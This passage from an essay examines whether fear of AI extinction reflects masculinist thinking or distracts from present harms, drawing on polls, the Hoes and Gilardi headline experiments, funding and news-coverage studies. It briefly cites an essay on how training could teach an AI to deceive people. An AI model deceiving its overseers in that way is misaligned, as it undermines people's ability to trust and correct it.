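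A belief's origin matters most when we rely on someone's judgment. The 2023 extinction statement is a single sentence with no argument, so its force comes from the people who signed it. Proof that they were projecting would remove most of that force. Similar proof about Ajeya Cotra would weaken her essay on how training could teach an AI to deceive people much less, because readers can check the steps themselves.

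In *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sceptic similarly argues that we should judge an argument on its merits and "not the pedigree of its proponent". The sceptic also doubts that experts deserve special trust on this subject, since a doctor reads a scan better than an eight-year-old does but may be no better at predicting the apocalypse. If that is right, the signatures were never strong evidence of AI risk, and showing that the signatories were projecting does little to weaken the case for it.

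Origin arguments are also easy to make against any position. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how societies should assess extreme risks, quotes a Washington Post article that traced the fear of AI to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Someone else could trace confidence in AI to the profits of the companies that sell it, or to the trust in authority that researchers found among unusually unworried white men. A useful origin argument therefore has to show that people hold their opinions because of the motive and not the evidence.

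Eric Schmidt's change of mind shows how hard it can be to tell why someone worries about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2016 Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed the idea of AI causing extinction, asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly through malicious use. His masculinity can't easily explain the change, because he was a man in both years. Advances in AI might explain it, but so might the opinions of the people around him.

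### The critics' best answers

Critics can reply to the polls that women have absorbed a story men wrote. This is plausible, and it is consistent with the claim that the story originated with men. But if women absorb the story as readily as men do, critics can't also claim that it has a special appeal to men.

The absorption theory implies that women who have seen few such stories should fear catastrophe much less than women who have seen many. It would count against the theory if they feared it just as much, or if most women in AI research who fear catastrophe began to fear it through their own technical work. A critic who insists that every woman has absorbed the story, however little of it she has seen, makes the theory untestable.

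Critics can also say that few people may think about AI causing extinction until a pollster asks about it. Rethink Priorities (2024) avoided this problem by asking people in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

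That 9% is far below the 37% of Americans who told YouGov in March 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a person can be concerned about a danger without putting it in the top three, but the difference suggests that prompting matters, though not that it affects women more. Men in the British survey were substantially more likely than women to mention nuclear weapons, so unprompted questions can reveal gender gaps. If women named AI unprompted as often as men did, the critics' answer would fail. With around 9% of people naming AI, a survey would need about 1,500 people, before allowing for weighting, to detect a 3-point gap between men and women.

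The critics' most careful answer is that "masculinist" describes a way of thinking, which women can share. Kielos-Marçal encourages this reading when she compares deadly AI to older monsters and writes that such fears "illuminate what really makes us anxious as a society". She adds that people are told to adapt to technology as if it were an unstoppable force. If fear of AI expresses a feeling of having no say, women and men should fear it about equally, because equal shares told Pew they had little or no control over AI in their lives. The near-equal shares in YouGov's extinction poll would then be consistent with the critics' view.

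On this reading, women's fears don't count against the claim because women can think in a masculinist way. But men can also think in other ways, so critics couldn't cite the number of men who warn about AI as evidence for the claim. They would also need to identify masculinist thinking by something other than fear of AI, such as people's views on dominance, since otherwise the claim is true by definition. If people who reject the idea that relationships are about domination feared AI catastrophe as much as people who accept it, that would weaken the claim, whatever the gender of either group.

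### Do extinction headlines distract people?

The neglect version, that catastrophe narratives crowd out attention to harms that fall on women, has been tested more directly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

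Each participant read five headlines with short opening texts, all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings.

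| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without making them consistently less worried about immediate harm. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, both increases for existential harm remained statistically significant, as did February's increase for immediate harm. In June, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

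The fall of 0.42 points in the May experiment is the only result that looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted *P* = 0.051), and the June experiment didn't reproduce it. June's published *P* value implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as May's but not a small one. Averaging the two experiments equally gives a fall of about 0.16 points, plus or minus about 0.2. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because half of May's participants were British, or because each person in May rated only one statement of each kind, while each person in June rated all of them.

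These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about attention, which critics say is scarce. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a newspaper can't put every danger on its front page. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants in the earlier experiments rank harms, which would be a better test of priorities, but their short article reports only the ratings. They measured opinions right after a single reading, and months of coverage could have a different effect. The immediate harms were general ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the ratings don't show what happens to concern about harms that fall mainly on women.

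The experiments do lend some support to the idea that women could have absorbed their fears from the press, because a few headlines made people see AI as more dangerous. The published article doesn't compare the effects on men and women, but Hoes and Gilardi have released their data. In June the standard error of the effects on capability was about 0.05 points, judging by the *P* values. The standard error of the difference between the effects on men and women would be about twice that, or 0.1. The data could therefore be used to detect a difference as large as the one between an effect of 0.35 points on men and 0.15 on women. This comparison would be a much better test of the appeal version than any of the polls.

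Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems, which is more cautious than the paper's title. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, welcomed the finding but objected to Hoes calling existential risk "sci-fi doom". It argued that the finding is more credible because any bias Hoes had would have favoured the opposite result. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepted the finding as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but noted that it does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

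### Money, laws and news coverage

Critics mostly make the neglect claim about institutions. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that effective altruism and longtermism, a related school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, it accuses AI executives of shifting attention from current harms to potential threats. According to an essay in Undark, society can deal with both in theory, but "in practice, money and attention are finite".

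Swoboda and colleagues broke this argument into steps and found most of them unsupported. One step is that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. Critics also say that politicians neglect present harms to legislate for future ones, but in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. A regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which might do nothing to stop a superintelligence.

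Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, so there is reason to check the paper's examples. They don't show what politicians would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction. A new law on deepfakes shows that politicians hadn't forgotten the issue, but they might otherwise have passed a stronger one. O'Sullivan's examples of neglected workers have the same weakness, because those workers might have been neglected anyway. Neither side has compared similar governments that heard different amounts about catastrophe.

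News coverage of AI doesn't seem to focus mainly on existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted coverage from around the world into six kinds of risk. Existential risk came fifth in most regions and fourth in Europe, while risks to society, such as economic and political ones, came first overall. Coverage of catastrophe is therefore unlikely to have pushed everything else out of the news. It could still have displaced some coverage of other harms, and the stories that ministers read may not be typical.

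Warning of extinction also seems to be a poor way to motivate the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a similar conclusion after testing messages on 1,063 people, although some of the researchers work for a group that campaigns on AI risk.

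If so, catastrophe narratives can hardly have drawn public energy away from present harms. But critics can use these results to make a different argument for the neglect version. Campaigners who spend money on extinction warnings may be choosing the message least likely to persuade people, and the same money might have won more support for rules against harms people already face.
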